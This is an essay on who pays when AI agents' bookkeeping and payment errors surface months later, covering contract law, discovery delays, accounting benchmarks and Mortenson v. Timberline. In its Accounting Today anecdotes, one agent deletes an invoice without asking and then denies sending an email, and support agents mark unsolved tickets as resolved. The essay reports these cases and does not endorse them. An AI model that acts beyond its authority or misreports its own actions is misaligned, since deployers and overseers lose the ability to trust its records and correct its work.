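# Who bears the cost when AI agent errors surface months later

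## How an error found months later becomes a cost, and for whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps of a business process itself, such as paying an invoice, posting an entry in the books, approving a claim or changing a customer's record. Some of its mistakes show up at once, because a payment bounces or a customer calls. Others look like correct entries and sit in the records for months. A latent error is a mistake whose effects nobody has noticed yet, and the discovery lag is the time until someone who bears its cost discovers it. Who pays depends on contracts, negligence law, insurance and bookkeeping, and most of the rules are much older than AI agents.

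In this hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The company is the deployer, meaning the business that uses the agent in its own processes. It pays $240,000 a year to the vendor, which sells the agent. The agent runs on an AI model from a model provider, which may be the vendor or another firm. Each month the agent handles $5 million of invoices, and from February 2025 to March 2026 it overpays by 2%. The deployer finds the error in April 2026.

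| The example in figures | |
|---|---|
| Invoices over 14 months, at $5 million a month | $70,000,000 |
| Overpayment, at 2% | $1,400,000 |
| Money that suppliers return | −$840,000 |
| Cost of tracing the errors | +$200,000 |
| Net loss | $760,000 |

Two percent is a lot for an organisation whose controls work. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, reports in *Recovery Audit 2021* (2021) that an auditor who searched the payments of 51 state agencies put the average failure rate at 0.05% of spending. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reports a figure much nearer the example. Trustmi, which sells payment-security software and so has an interest in the answer, counted errors worth $1 in every $48 across $240 billion of payments in a year, and stopped them before the money left. The two figures measure different things at different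 organisations, but the gap between them gives some idea of what a last check before payment might be worth. An agent can remove such checks without anyone explicitly deciding to remove them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine under a single identity controls that were once divided among several people.

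### Where the loss rests if nobody moves it

In April 2026 the deployer bears the $760,000 loss simply because the money left its account. Others could still bear part of it. Customers pay if the deployer raises its prices. The vendor pays if its contract or the law requires it to, and may then try to recover the money from the model provider. An insurer pays if a policy covers the event, and taxpayers pay if the deployer is a public body. If the agent had underpaid suppliers instead, they would have borne the loss from the first month.

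Of the $760,000, the suppliers have $560,000. Only the $200,000 spent on tracing went on work that nobody would otherwise have wanted. Economists have argued on similar grounds that the law should worry less about purely financial losses, since one party's loss is often another's gain. Farnsworth (2016) sets out this argument in *The Economic Loss Rule* and notes that courts have not relied on it, because they also care about unjust transfers of wealth. The courts' concern seems right for the deployer, since the suppliers' gain does not reduce its loss.

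In common-law systems, a loss stays by default with whoever suffers it. Shifting it to someone else takes lawyers, investigators and court time without undoing the harm, so the law requires a reason for doing so. Whoever wants to shift the loss must identify a contract, a legal duty or an insurance policy that covers it, and then prove what happened. When an error is found months later, they must do this with evidence that is already months old.

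The contract between deployer and vendor is the obvious place to look, and a few of its terms do most of the work.

A warranty is a contractual promise that a product or service will meet a stated standard, often for a stated time. If the vendor warranted that the agent would pay invoices correctly, the deployer has a claim for each incorrect payment made while the warranty was in force. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, typically claims by outsiders. An indemnity limited to outsiders' claims would not cover the overpayments, because no outsider has sued the deployer over them.

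Contracts also distinguish direct losses, which flow from the failure itself, from consequential losses, which follow indirectly, such as profit the deployer would have made with the missing cash. They often exclude liability for consequential losses. The overpayments look like direct losses. The tracing costs are harder to classify, as is the part of the loss that exists only because some suppliers would not return the money.

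The contract's liability cap also limits how much one party can owe the other, often to twelve months of fees, which is $240,000 in the example. A deployer that wins every argument about warranty and directness still bears the remaining $520,000.

Buyers accept liability caps knowingly, even though the caps can look absurd after a loss, and sometimes the seller quotes a price for doing without one. *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*, an opinion piece from the law firm Miller Nash, describes a property developer, Donatelli, who hired an engineering firm for an estimated $33,150. The contract capped the engineer's liability at its fee. The engineer offered to lift the cap for another $1,650, about 5% more, and the developer declined. The project went badly, and the developer claimed over $1.5 million.

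### Why suing for negligence seldom gets around the contract

In many US states, the deployer cannot get around a contractual cap by suing the vendor for negligence, because of the economic loss rule. Pure economic loss means money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. In the narrow form that Farnsworth defends, the rule bars negligence claims for such loss when it results from the negotiation or performance of a contract between the two parties. Farnsworth was the reporter, in effect the lead drafter, for a restatement of this area of law since published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

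The main reason for the rule is that these losses arise from deals, and people entering a deal can prepare for the risk by insuring, investigating the product or bargaining for better terms. A court that later allocated the same risk by its own idea of reasonable care would override what the parties had agreed and perhaps reflected in the price. Chief Justice Hecht (2014), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, described the rule as reflecting a preference for allocating some economic risks by contract. The argument is strongest where both sides negotiated and weaker where a small deployer clicked through a vendor's standard terms, though the rule does not obviously change for that reason.

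In one of Farnsworth's illustrations, a buyer purchases a house after the seller carelessly assures them that the septic system works, when it does not. The buyer has a good contract claim, but the contract or local law may allow only a short time to complain. If that time has run out, the buyer will want to sue for negligence instead, but the rule forbids it because the deadline would otherwise mean nothing. A deployer that discovers an error after its warranty has lapsed is in the same position.

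The rule does not block claims for fraud, because people do not normally treat the chance that the other side is lying as one more risk to allocate. It also does not block negligence claims by clients against their own lawyers, accountants and similar professionals. An agent that keeps a company's books does much of what an accountant does. A deployer might try to argue that its vendor should therefore be treated like one, though the vendor would presumably answer that it sells software.

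It is even harder to recover losses from a model provider that has no contract with the deployer. Farnsworth argues that a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss must rest on a specific ground, such as work done to give the claimant something to rely on. Investors can sometimes sue an accountant whose audit was meant to persuade them, but a builder cannot sue a consultant hired by a town to inspect the builder's work, even if a careless report forces the builder to redo it. A provider that supplies a model to a vendor looks more like the consultant.

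These rules vary by state. By Farnsworth's count, American cases used the phrase "economic loss rule" or a close variant fewer than thirty times before 1985 and more than 5,000 times in the three decades after, and courts have not meant the same thing by it. Washington, the source of the septic-tank example, replaced the rule in 2010 with a test that asks whether the defendant owed a duty independent of the contract. Under that test, the negligence claims of the developer with the $33,150 contract survived the engineer's motion to dismiss. Miller Nash thinks the decision severely weakened contracts, and four judges dissented from it.

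### Three delays

"Found late" can refer to three delays, which do different damage. The first is the time before anyone finds the error. The second is any time the finder waits before telling the people who bear the cost. The third is the time from then until somebody pays.

The error repeats during the first delay. If the deployer in the example had caught it after a month, the overpayment would have been $100,000. The chief technology officer of Billtrust, which sells payments software and has its own products to promote, makes the same point in PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026). At a 1% error rate, a hundred problems a day implies 10,000 transactions a day, and after fourteen months there would be about 42,000 mistakes to correct.

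The best large body of data on how losses grow with time covers fraud rather than honest error. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on 2,402 cases reported by the people who investigated them. The median loss was $40,000 when the fraud was found within six months, $150,000 at 13 to 18 months and $1.115 million after more than five years. Billing schemes ran for a median of 14 months, the same as the agent in the example. The sums do not carry over to agents, because each investigator described the largest case they had worked on and nearly nine in ten cases involved deliberate concealment. But losses from an honest error also grow with time if the error keeps happening.

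Money also gets harder to recover over time. A supplier that still trades with the deployer can deduct the overpayment from its next invoice, but by the time the error is found it may have closed. Among the fraud victims, 56% recovered nothing and 15% recovered everything. Deployers should recover more from honest suppliers than victims do from thieves, so the example assumes a recovery rate of 60%.

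Evidence also gets lost over time. When the Texas auditor began work in 2020 on payments going back to September 2015, agencies had already purged some of the 2016 documents under state retention policies. With an AI agent, the logs may expire and the employee who configured it may leave. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, and then nobody can run the old invoice through the old system to see what it does.

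The vendor can then argue, perhaps correctly, that the error was already in the invoice. The 2026 overpayment study by apexanalytix, which earns money from recovering overpayments, attributes 18% of losses to duplicate payments, 14% to cancelled invoices, contracts or services, and 13% to pricing discrepancies. *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (Bacudo, 2026) reports the firm's view that many of these begin in purchasing or logistics, before the bill reaches accounts payable.

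The second delay begins when the person or company that finds the error is not the one losing money. A vendor may notice a fault while helping one customer, fix it for all customers and tell none of them. An employee may stay quiet for fear of blame. In such cases, the deployer's discovery lag continues even though someone else knows about the error. If the vendor has fixed the agent, the errors stop, but past payments keep getting harder to recover. If it hasn't, new errors also accumulate. The delay can also let the deadline for a legal claim pass, or push the claim into a year covered by a different insurance policy.

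During the third delay, everyone knows about the error, and the costs come from arguing over it. The Texas auditor flagged 477 duplicate payments worth $3.6 million. Agencies disputed 212 of them, worth $2.5 million, often with a reasonable explanation, such as that the supplier had already refunded the money or that the second payment was a correction. The Texas Comptroller (2023) reported $840,613 in valid claims, of which the state had collected $205,475 when the auditor's contract ended in August 2021. By then the oldest payments in the review were almost six years old. If a debtor goes out of business during this delay, a valid claim against it becomes worthless.

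### How late errors come to light

The cheapest detection method is reconciliation, which compares two independent records of the same thing, such as the deployer's ledger and a supplier's statement. Only 5% of the frauds in the ACFE data were first detected through reconciliation, but those had run for a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for frauds detected through a tip and 18 months for those found by an external auditor. Automated transaction monitoring was slightly faster, at 7 months.

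Reconciliation works only when the records being compared are made independently. If one agent both pays the invoice and writes the ledger entry, the payment and the entry will agree whether or not the payment was right. Matching rules also miss near-duplicate invoices. At one multinational, Trustmi found 59 invoices that the company had probably paid twice. In 61% of those cases the invoice numbers differed slightly, and eight in ten had gone through the standard check against a purchase order.

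Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. Tips may be less effective when software makes the error. Investigators saw at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters, most commonly living beyond their means, which an AI agent would not show. A supplier underpaid by $5,000 will call within weeks, while one overpaid by the same amount may not look into it very hard. Suppliers therefore have the least reason to report the errors that cost the deployer most directly.

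That leaves room for recovery auditors, firms that review old payments in exchange for a share of the money they recover. PRGX's *How much does a recovery audit cost*, a page from one such firm, says that in many cases a client who recovers no cash owes nothing. The Texas Comptroller's *Recovery Audit 2014* (2014) reports a 14% fee under an earlier contract and an industry range of 20 to 40%. The fee under the 2020 contract was 22.5%. At that rate, the fee on the $840,000 that suppliers return in the example would be $189,000, close to the $200,000 the deployer spends on tracing.

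These auditors usually review payments long after they were made. Texas signed the earlier contract in March 2012 to examine payments from fiscal years 2009 and 2010. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) lets the auditors of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, review about three years of past claims. How far back auditors should go is disputed, because the people who received the money have to find the old paperwork. An evaluation for the Colorado General Assembly found that the state's Medicaid auditor, which is paid an 18% fee, could review a shorter period without much change in recoveries.

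Paying auditors a share of what they recover affects which errors they find. Congress required Medicare to pay its recovery auditors this way, and the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* records the criticism that it encourages them to deny claims aggressively. Texas had the opposite problem. Its auditor made 6,530 phone calls and sent 19,816 emails for a fee of about $46,000 (22.5% of $205,475), and declined to renew, saying the work was not profitable. A fairly reliable AI agent could create the same problem, because its errors might be too sparse for auditors on commission to look for but still expensive for the people they affect.

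External auditors check whether the accounts as a whole are materially right, and a 2% drift in supplier payments may be too small to count. Journalists tend to be the last to find an error. They matter most when the people who lost money are customers or contractors who cannot see the records, and whose complaints the company has already checked against those same records and rejected.

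## What tests show about the errors AI agents leave in records

Before putting an AI agent to work, deployers want to know how often it will get records wrong. Most tests of AI agents are a poor guide to this because they grade one finished piece of work straight away, whereas latent errors build up over many rounds of work on the same records without checks in between. A few recent tests come closer to those conditions.

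### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how a document changes when someone repeatedly has an AI model edit it and never checks the result. The test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music. Each document is a few pages long and comes with related files that the model does not need.

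Normally someone has to write out the correct answer to every task in such a test. The three researchers avoided this by choosing edits that can be exactly reversed. For example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a fresh session. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so any difference is an error. The merged ledger, including any errors, then goes through another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts into euros and back. This continues for ten pairs, or twenty interactions.

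For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares those. Comparing the texts letter by letter would not work, because one wrong digit can matter more than a reshuffled page. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. A score of 100 means that all the content was preserved. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not affect it.

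The researchers also tried general-purpose methods of comparing documents, including asking the AI model GPT 5.4 to judge their similarity. None of these accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the purpose-built scores. This is probably a concern for deployers that plan to have a second AI model check the first one's work, although comparing two whole documents is harder than checking one invoice against one order.

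The 19 models tested lost half the content on average after twenty interactions. The three best models at the time lost about 25% on average, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 80.9. The table gives the scores of those three and of two others discussed next. A critical failure is a pair of edits that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by interaction 2 | By interaction 20 |
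|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 71.5% |

A buyer who runs a short trial sees something like the scores after two interactions, when GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were practically level. If each pair of edits did as much damage as the first, both would keep about 40% of the content after ten pairs. GPT 5 actually kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%. The five best models after two interactions were also the five best after twenty, so a short trial may help a buyer choose between vendors, but it is a bad way to estimate how much damage to expect.

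Laban and colleagues found that critical failures caused about 80% of the total loss, and that the rounds between them were nearly perfect. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in more than half of its full runs, yet a buyer who watched only the first pair of edits would have seen no critical failure about six times in seven. In the hypothetical example, a flawless trial in January 2025 could still be followed by fourteen months of overpayments from February.

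The type of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept items but got them wrong. Counting the entries in a ledger will reveal that one is missing, but not that one has the wrong amount. So better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them are the kind that stays hidden.

Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60 on documents ten times as long. This gap between short and long documents was about five times larger after twenty interactions than after two, so a small trial on short files would mislead a buyer about the effects of both document length and repeated use.

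### How far those results carry over

DELEGATE-52 is harsher than most office work. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and usually had to rewrite each document in full. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models did slightly worse, by 6 points on average, but those tools fall short of a commercial product. After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the test as a stress test and pointed out that production systems can limit such damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. Microsoft employs all three researchers and sells AI systems for offices, but the point is fair. Accounting software, for example, rejects entries whose debits and credits do not match, a check that a text file lacks.

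Some evidence suggests that better tools do not fully solve the problem. *DocOps* (2026), a later test of agents that edit documents in their original file formats, combined various models with various sets of tools. Performance still fell substantially when a task required keeping track of many dependent steps. Common failures included losing track of the overall state of the work and damaging the file's structure.

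The models in DELEGATE-52 are also out of date. After twenty interactions, OpenAI's GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Models have kept improving since. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first in DELEGATE-52, scores 0.3% on the finance tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests models on long professional assignments. The current leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 42.5%. The best models of late 2026 would very likely lose much less than 25% of a document, but it is hard to guess how much less from DAYJOB, which is a different test. The gap between short and long trials might well remain, because rare failures are hard to spot in a small sample however good the model is.

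### A year of one company's books

An older test, AccountingBench, came closer to actual bookkeeping. In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, gave several models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books, which means recording everything that happened in a month and making the balances agree with outside evidence such as bank statements. Penrose then compared the models' balances with a human accountant's.

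Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Some of the drift occurs because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an error in January is still there in December unless someone corrects it. An accountant who can't reconcile an account will usually stop and look for the reason. The models in AccountingBench sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, then struggled to undo their mistakes. As the errors accumulated, the models stopped trying to correct them, and more errors followed.

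These were 2025 models working on one company's accounts, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate for a current product. The pattern still matters to buyers, because a trial that ended with the first month's close would have looked like a success. For comparison with AccountingBench, Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers of firms whose accountants stayed involved while using AI bookkeeping tools. They finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average, and quality did not fall. Those accountants could catch a mistake in January before it became part of February's opening balance.

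### Mostly right and entirely right

In July 2026, Mercor, which supplies expert-made data to AI companies, and Ramp, which sells financial software, published a much larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). For the test, 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Each company's books stop at a month-end, and the agent has to reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain differences from the budget or work out what the company owes but has not yet paid. A typical task requires seven or eight files, which the agent must usually find for itself. The experts also wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria per task for grading the answers.

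The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the points on average but met every point in only 9.5% of its attempts. Each model tried every task eight times. Fable 5 got 20.1% of the tasks entirely right at least once and 1.9% entirely right all eight times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on that last measure, at 2.6%.

Fable 5 met 56.4% of the points but got only 9.5% of its answers entirely right, mostly because an answer with 14 points has 14 chances to go wrong. If the points were independent, a model that met each one 56.4% of the time would meet all 14 about once in 3,000 attempts. Fable 5 did far better than that because its successes clustered, with some answers right throughout and others wrong in many places. To get a 14-point task entirely right nine times out of ten without supervision, a model with independent errors would have to meet each point more than 99%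 of the time.

Fable 5 completed 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, its 9.5% success rate per try would have let it complete about 55%, so it got a small group of tasks right fairly often and most of the others never. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt. This is somewhat reassuring for a deployer, because a long enough trial could show which jobs an agent can do and which it should leave to a person.

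Which score matters depends on who checks the work afterwards. If an accountant reviews every answer, an answer that is 56% right may still save time. If the answer goes straight into the ledger, the strict score is closer to what the deployer needs. The score for eight correct attempts out of eight is closer still, because an agent that pays invoices does the same job every month. None of these scores accounts for the amount of money involved, so a small labelling mistake and a missing $23,500 each lose one point.

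The $23,500 comes from a sample task set in a small law firm. The firm had paid outside lawyers to work on a client's case and recorded their fees as an ordinary expense instead of as a recoverable advance. The agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to check whether the firm had classified such costs correctly. It compared the list of advances with the matching general ledger account and found that both were zero. It reported that the two agreed, corrected the labels on three items worth $2,950 and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment.

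Both records stood at zero because neither included the fees. The agent had found the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document that made the fees recoverable. Benchek and colleagues count it as a second mistake that the agent took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. An error like this becomes latent because the report reads well and the balances agree, so a busy manager would have little reason to look further.

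The best models usually find the right documents. The researchers classified 74 poor answers from the top three models and found that reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of each model's total. None of the 74 came from misusing a tool. Often a model retrieved the correct file and even calculated the correct intermediate figure, then applied the wrong rule to it. In one case, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular use. Anyone who later checked that entry for supporting paperwork would have found the report.

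APEX-Accounting understates how well AI agents do ordinary accounting work. Leading models scored well on many of its 599 candidate tasks, and the final benchmark kept only the companies with the hardest ones. Paying a routine invoice that matches an order is much easier, so a deployer cannot use the 9.5% success rate to estimate how many bad payments to expect.

The test offers little evidence that better software around the model will solve the problem. The researchers ran eight of the nine models in a set-up that copied the infrastructure Ramp uses for its own agents, and the average score rose by 1.2 points. But they left out the specialised skills in Ramp's commercial product, which may provide much of the benefit.

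Newer models already outperform the ones in the paper. On Surge AI's finance tasks, Claude Fable 5 scores 18.3%, less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score. But the newest models still score low under strict grading. On 50 professional tax assignments, the top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting 95% of the grading points.

### Whether agents mention what went wrong

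A mistake does not stay hidden for long if the agent reports it. APEX-Accounting provides almost no evidence on whether agents do so, because it removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information. For an agent that pays bills, asking may be the most valuable thing it can do. If it cannot find the contract that sets a supplier's price, it can stop and tell someone, or it can pay the invoiced amount, which could be an overpayment that nobody knows about.

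What an agent is allowed to do also affects whether anyone hears about a problem in time. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, describes an agent that monitored the company's course sales. It mistook a client's legitimate purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. Because the agent could not change anything itself, Choi caught the mistake before any money moved.

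Asking an agent what it did may not establish what happened. In Accounting Today, Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, describes an agent he built to keep the books of a made-up company. It received two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount on the same day, decided they were duplicates and deleted one without asking. It also emailed a vendor to reschedule a delivery, then denied sending the email and asked Harris for proof. This is one executive's account of an experiment, and Sage has an interest in people continuing to buy dedicated accounting software, but it illustrates why a deployer needs logs that the agent cannot write or change.

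### Late discoveries in real companies

The AI failures that reach the news are mostly of the opposite kind. *Tom's Hardware* is a typical source of such stories.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Such a loss can be severe, but the owner notices it when they open the folder. A company likewise notices when an agent wipes its database, because the software that relies on it stops working. At that point the logs are still recent, and any warranty is probably still in force. A deployer can therefore learn little from deleted files about errors that look like correct entries.

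Latent errors by AI agents appear in practitioners' anecdotes. Kacee Johnson, who runs a foundation for accounting firms that use AI, told Accounting Today about technology companies whose support agents closed customers' tickets without solving the problem. The companies' figures showed the tickets as resolved, and nobody discovered the error until the customers came back, usually angrier. Johnson named no companies and gave no dates or sums.

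The most detailed bookkeeping case comes from The CAS Cache, a newsletter for accounting firms. In *The Books Only Appeared to Be Overstated by $527k*, Luke Templin describes helping a friend whose AI agent had been working in QuickBooks Online, a widely used accounting program. For several bank accounts, the transactions recorded in QuickBooks were far from matching the bank's records. Templin and his friend went back through a few months of reconciliations to find out why.

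The main trouble was customers' payments. When a customer pays an invoice, the bookkeeper should link the payment to the invoice already in the books. The agent apparently could not match payments to invoices, so it created new transactions, which can make a business look as if it has received the same money twice. It filed them under "Ask My Accountant", a category for items that need a professional's attention. In a sense the agent had flagged the problem, but nobody seems to have looked there for some time.

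Other transactions were missing. Templin first suspected that the agent had deleted them, but found no sign of this in the program's audit log and guessed that the agent had never entered them. Even with the log and only a few months of records to examine, Templin could not be sure of the cause.

The $527,000 was a misstatement in the books, not money that had left the bank. The cost was the work of correcting the records, which the owner could not afford. This is one practitioner's account of one business. It does not give the date of the first error or the size of the clean-up bill, and it mentions no claim against the agent's vendor.

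The public record contains many anecdotes and test results, but very few cases that give the date of an agent's error, the date of its discovery, the loss and who paid. This is partly because businesses have only recently begun to let AI agents change their records unsupervised. A company that finds an error also has little reason to publicise it, and may settle with its vendor in private. Some errors that agents made in 2026 will not be discovered until 2027 or later. The shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such errors are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common either. Disputes over older software and outsourced clerical work are much better documented, because courts and investigators have had years to establish what happened and who paid.

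## Mortenson v. Timberline: a software bug in a construction bid

On 2 December 1993, the building contractor M.A. Mortenson was preparing a bid for work at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Its estimators used Precision Bid Analysis, a program from the software company Timberline that compares subcontractors' prices and finds the cheapest combination for the whole job. The program kept stopping with the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate." Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won, then learned that it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended. The Washington Supreme Court held in *M.A. Mortenson Company, Inc. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) that Timberline owed at most the price of the software.

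The warning was less clear than it sounds. In the state Court of Appeals' earlier ruling, *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp* (1999), Judge Webster writes that two employees restarted the program after an abort and went back to where they had been working. The figures they had entered still looked right, so they assumed they could carry on. Webster counts five to seven aborts, while the Supreme Court counts 19.

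Mortenson sued for breach of warranty in December 1995. In August 1996 it found an internal Timberline memorandum dated 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the program. In it, Timberline described a bug that appeared only when four conditions occurred together, and concluded that the bug did "not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had encountered the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version.

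No court decided whether the bug caused the low bid. Timberline won without a trial because the judges concluded that Mortenson would lose even if its account of the facts was true. *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, reports that Timberline's president, Curtis Peltz, told the magazine that the contractor's own operating system and staff were to blame. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Mortenson might not have won the job at its intended price, and one of its executives told ENR that the project, whose scope changed greatly, made a profit in the end.

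### How the licence became part of the contract

In July 1993 Mortenson sent Timberline's dealer a purchase order for eight copies of the software, and the dealer signed it. The order did not limit anyone's liability, but a licence printed on the diskette pouches and inside the manuals did. Under the licence, anyone who used the program accepted the terms, and a buyer who disagreed with them could return the program for a refund. Mortenson said its staff never saw the licence because the dealer had unpacked and installed the software. The dealer gave a different account, but the court assumed Mortenson's was true for the purpose of its ruling.

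The judges first decided that the purchase order was not the complete agreement. It set an hourly rate for support but not the number of hours, left the price of a future upgrade to be decided later, and did not include the usual statement that it contained everything the parties had agreed to.

Mortenson replied that the licence still came too late. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that US states have enacted, terms that a seller adds to an existing contract may fail if they change it materially. The court held that the contract was still forming, so Timberline had not added terms to an existing one. The code recognises an agreement even when nobody can say when the parties made it. The order had settled price and quantity, the licence supplied further terms, and Mortenson accepted them by using the software, whether or not it had read them. The court called this a "layered"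 contract. It also noted that Mortenson had used licensed Timberline software since at least 1990 and that such licences were normal in the industry.

Justice Sanders, dissenting in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.*, thought the contract was complete once the dealer signed the order. On that view, the licence was only a proposal to change that contract, which Mortenson could accept expressly or by its conduct. Mortenson had not agreed expressly, so Sanders would have sent the case back to decide whether its conduct amounted to agreement. A seller that considers a term essential can, after all, refuse to ship until the buyer accepts it.

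Sanders probably gives the more natural account of what the two companies did in July 1993. His reasoning would protect few buyers of AI agents, though, because a vendor can require a signature or a click before it gives access. His dissent also does not rely on the more troubling part of the case, which is that Timberline knew about the bug.

### Why the limit on damages stood

A court can refuse to enforce a contract term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Washington's courts consider both how the parties made the deal and how harsh the term is. They presume that a limit on consequential damages in a contract between businesses is fair unless the buyer shows otherwise.

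Mortenson could not show that the deal was made unfairly. The licence was in capital letters, the opening screen referred to it, and Mortenson was an experienced buyer. Mortenson also argued that the term was too harsh because Timberline had known about the defect and kept quiet. The Supreme Court said that judges must assess a term as of the time of the contract, so a defect discovered later cannot make it unfair. It drew on an official comment to the code that approves such limits as a way of allocating "unknown or undeterminable risks".

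This is the weakest step in the ruling, since by July 1993 Timberline knew about the bug and Mortenson did not. Webster had dealt with the point more directly, reasoning that the memorandum showed Timberline thought the bug obscure and that there was no evidence Timberline knew it could produce a wrong bid. Read that way, the case does not let a vendor knowingly sell software that gives wrong answers.

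The licence excluded damages of every type and capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee. Peltz mentioned a price of $990 to ENR. If Mortenson paid about that much for each of the nine copies it eventually bought, the cap was under $9,000, or less than half a percent of the loss it claimed. Jeff Jinnett, a computer lawyer, told ENR that vendors leave the fee recoverable because courts may award consequential damages if a contract's only remedy fails completely, and a refund prevents that.

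A fraud claim might have avoided the cap. Mortenson's lawyers had the memorandum in August 1996 but did not ask to add claims for fraud and misrepresentation until January 1998, five months after the trial judge had dismissed the case. They said they had been concentrating on the contract issues. The Court of Appeals did not accept that excuse, and Mortenson left the point out of its petition to the Supreme Court, so the courts did not decide whether Timberline's silence amounted to fraud.

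### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Webster argued on economic grounds that limits on damages keep software affordable, because vendors would otherwise pass the cost of large claims on to all their customers. Peltz illustrated this for ENR by asking whether the program should cost $990 or $30,000.

The higher figure looks inflated. An extra $29,000 per copy would cover a $1.95 million loss on about one copy in 67, a high rate for a bug that appears only under four unusual conditions. Legal costs and unfounded claims would add something to the seller's expenses. But the argument does not depend on Peltz's number. A contractor that bids for $70 million hospitals can lose far more from a wrong total than one that bids for garages. If the seller covered those losses and charged both the same price, the small firm would be paying for the large one's risk. The large firm knows what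 it has at stake and can check its own bids.

Economists who study liability often ask who could have avoided a loss at the least cost. Making that party bear the loss gives it a reason to prevent it. Before May 1993, that party was probably the contractor. Timberline would have needed extensive testing to find the bug, whereas a user could compare the total with its subcontractors' prices. According to Peltz, the user could also press the F-6 key at the end to recalculate the whole bid, but Mortenson's estimators did not.

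After the memorandum, Timberline could have prevented the loss cheaply by sending its customers a letter or a diskette, whereas the customers would have had to check every bid indefinitely for a fault nobody had described to them. On the day of the bid, though, only Mortenson could see the aborts and decide to recalculate.

So either company could easily have prevented the loss, but the ruling gave only Mortenson a strong reason to prevent such losses. Timberline had some reasons apart from the ruling. It sent newer versions to some customers, and Peltz said that Timberline's insurance deductible, the part of a claim it pays itself, rose by 400% even though it won the case.

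A narrower rule could have left the cap in place for bugs that the seller did not know about. The American Law Institute later proposed one, which its drafters, Hillman and O'Rourke, explain in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. A paid supplier would promise that the software has no material hidden defects that the supplier knew of at the time of transfer. A defect is hidden if the testing the user did, or should have done, would not reveal it. Software companies objected that the rule would increase litigation, and they wanted the option to disclaim the promise. The drafters answered that a supplier can avoid liability by disclosing the defect. That seems persuasive, because disclosure costs far less than insuring every customer. The proposal is not law unless a court adopts it, and even under it Timberline could still have argued that its bug was not material.

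### Errors that give no warning

Mortenson saw error messages and, soon after winning the contract, learned that its bid was too low. An AI agent's overpayments to suppliers may go unnoticed for fourteen months. Two years after *Mortenson*, the same court applied the case's reasoning to an error that was similarly slow to surface.

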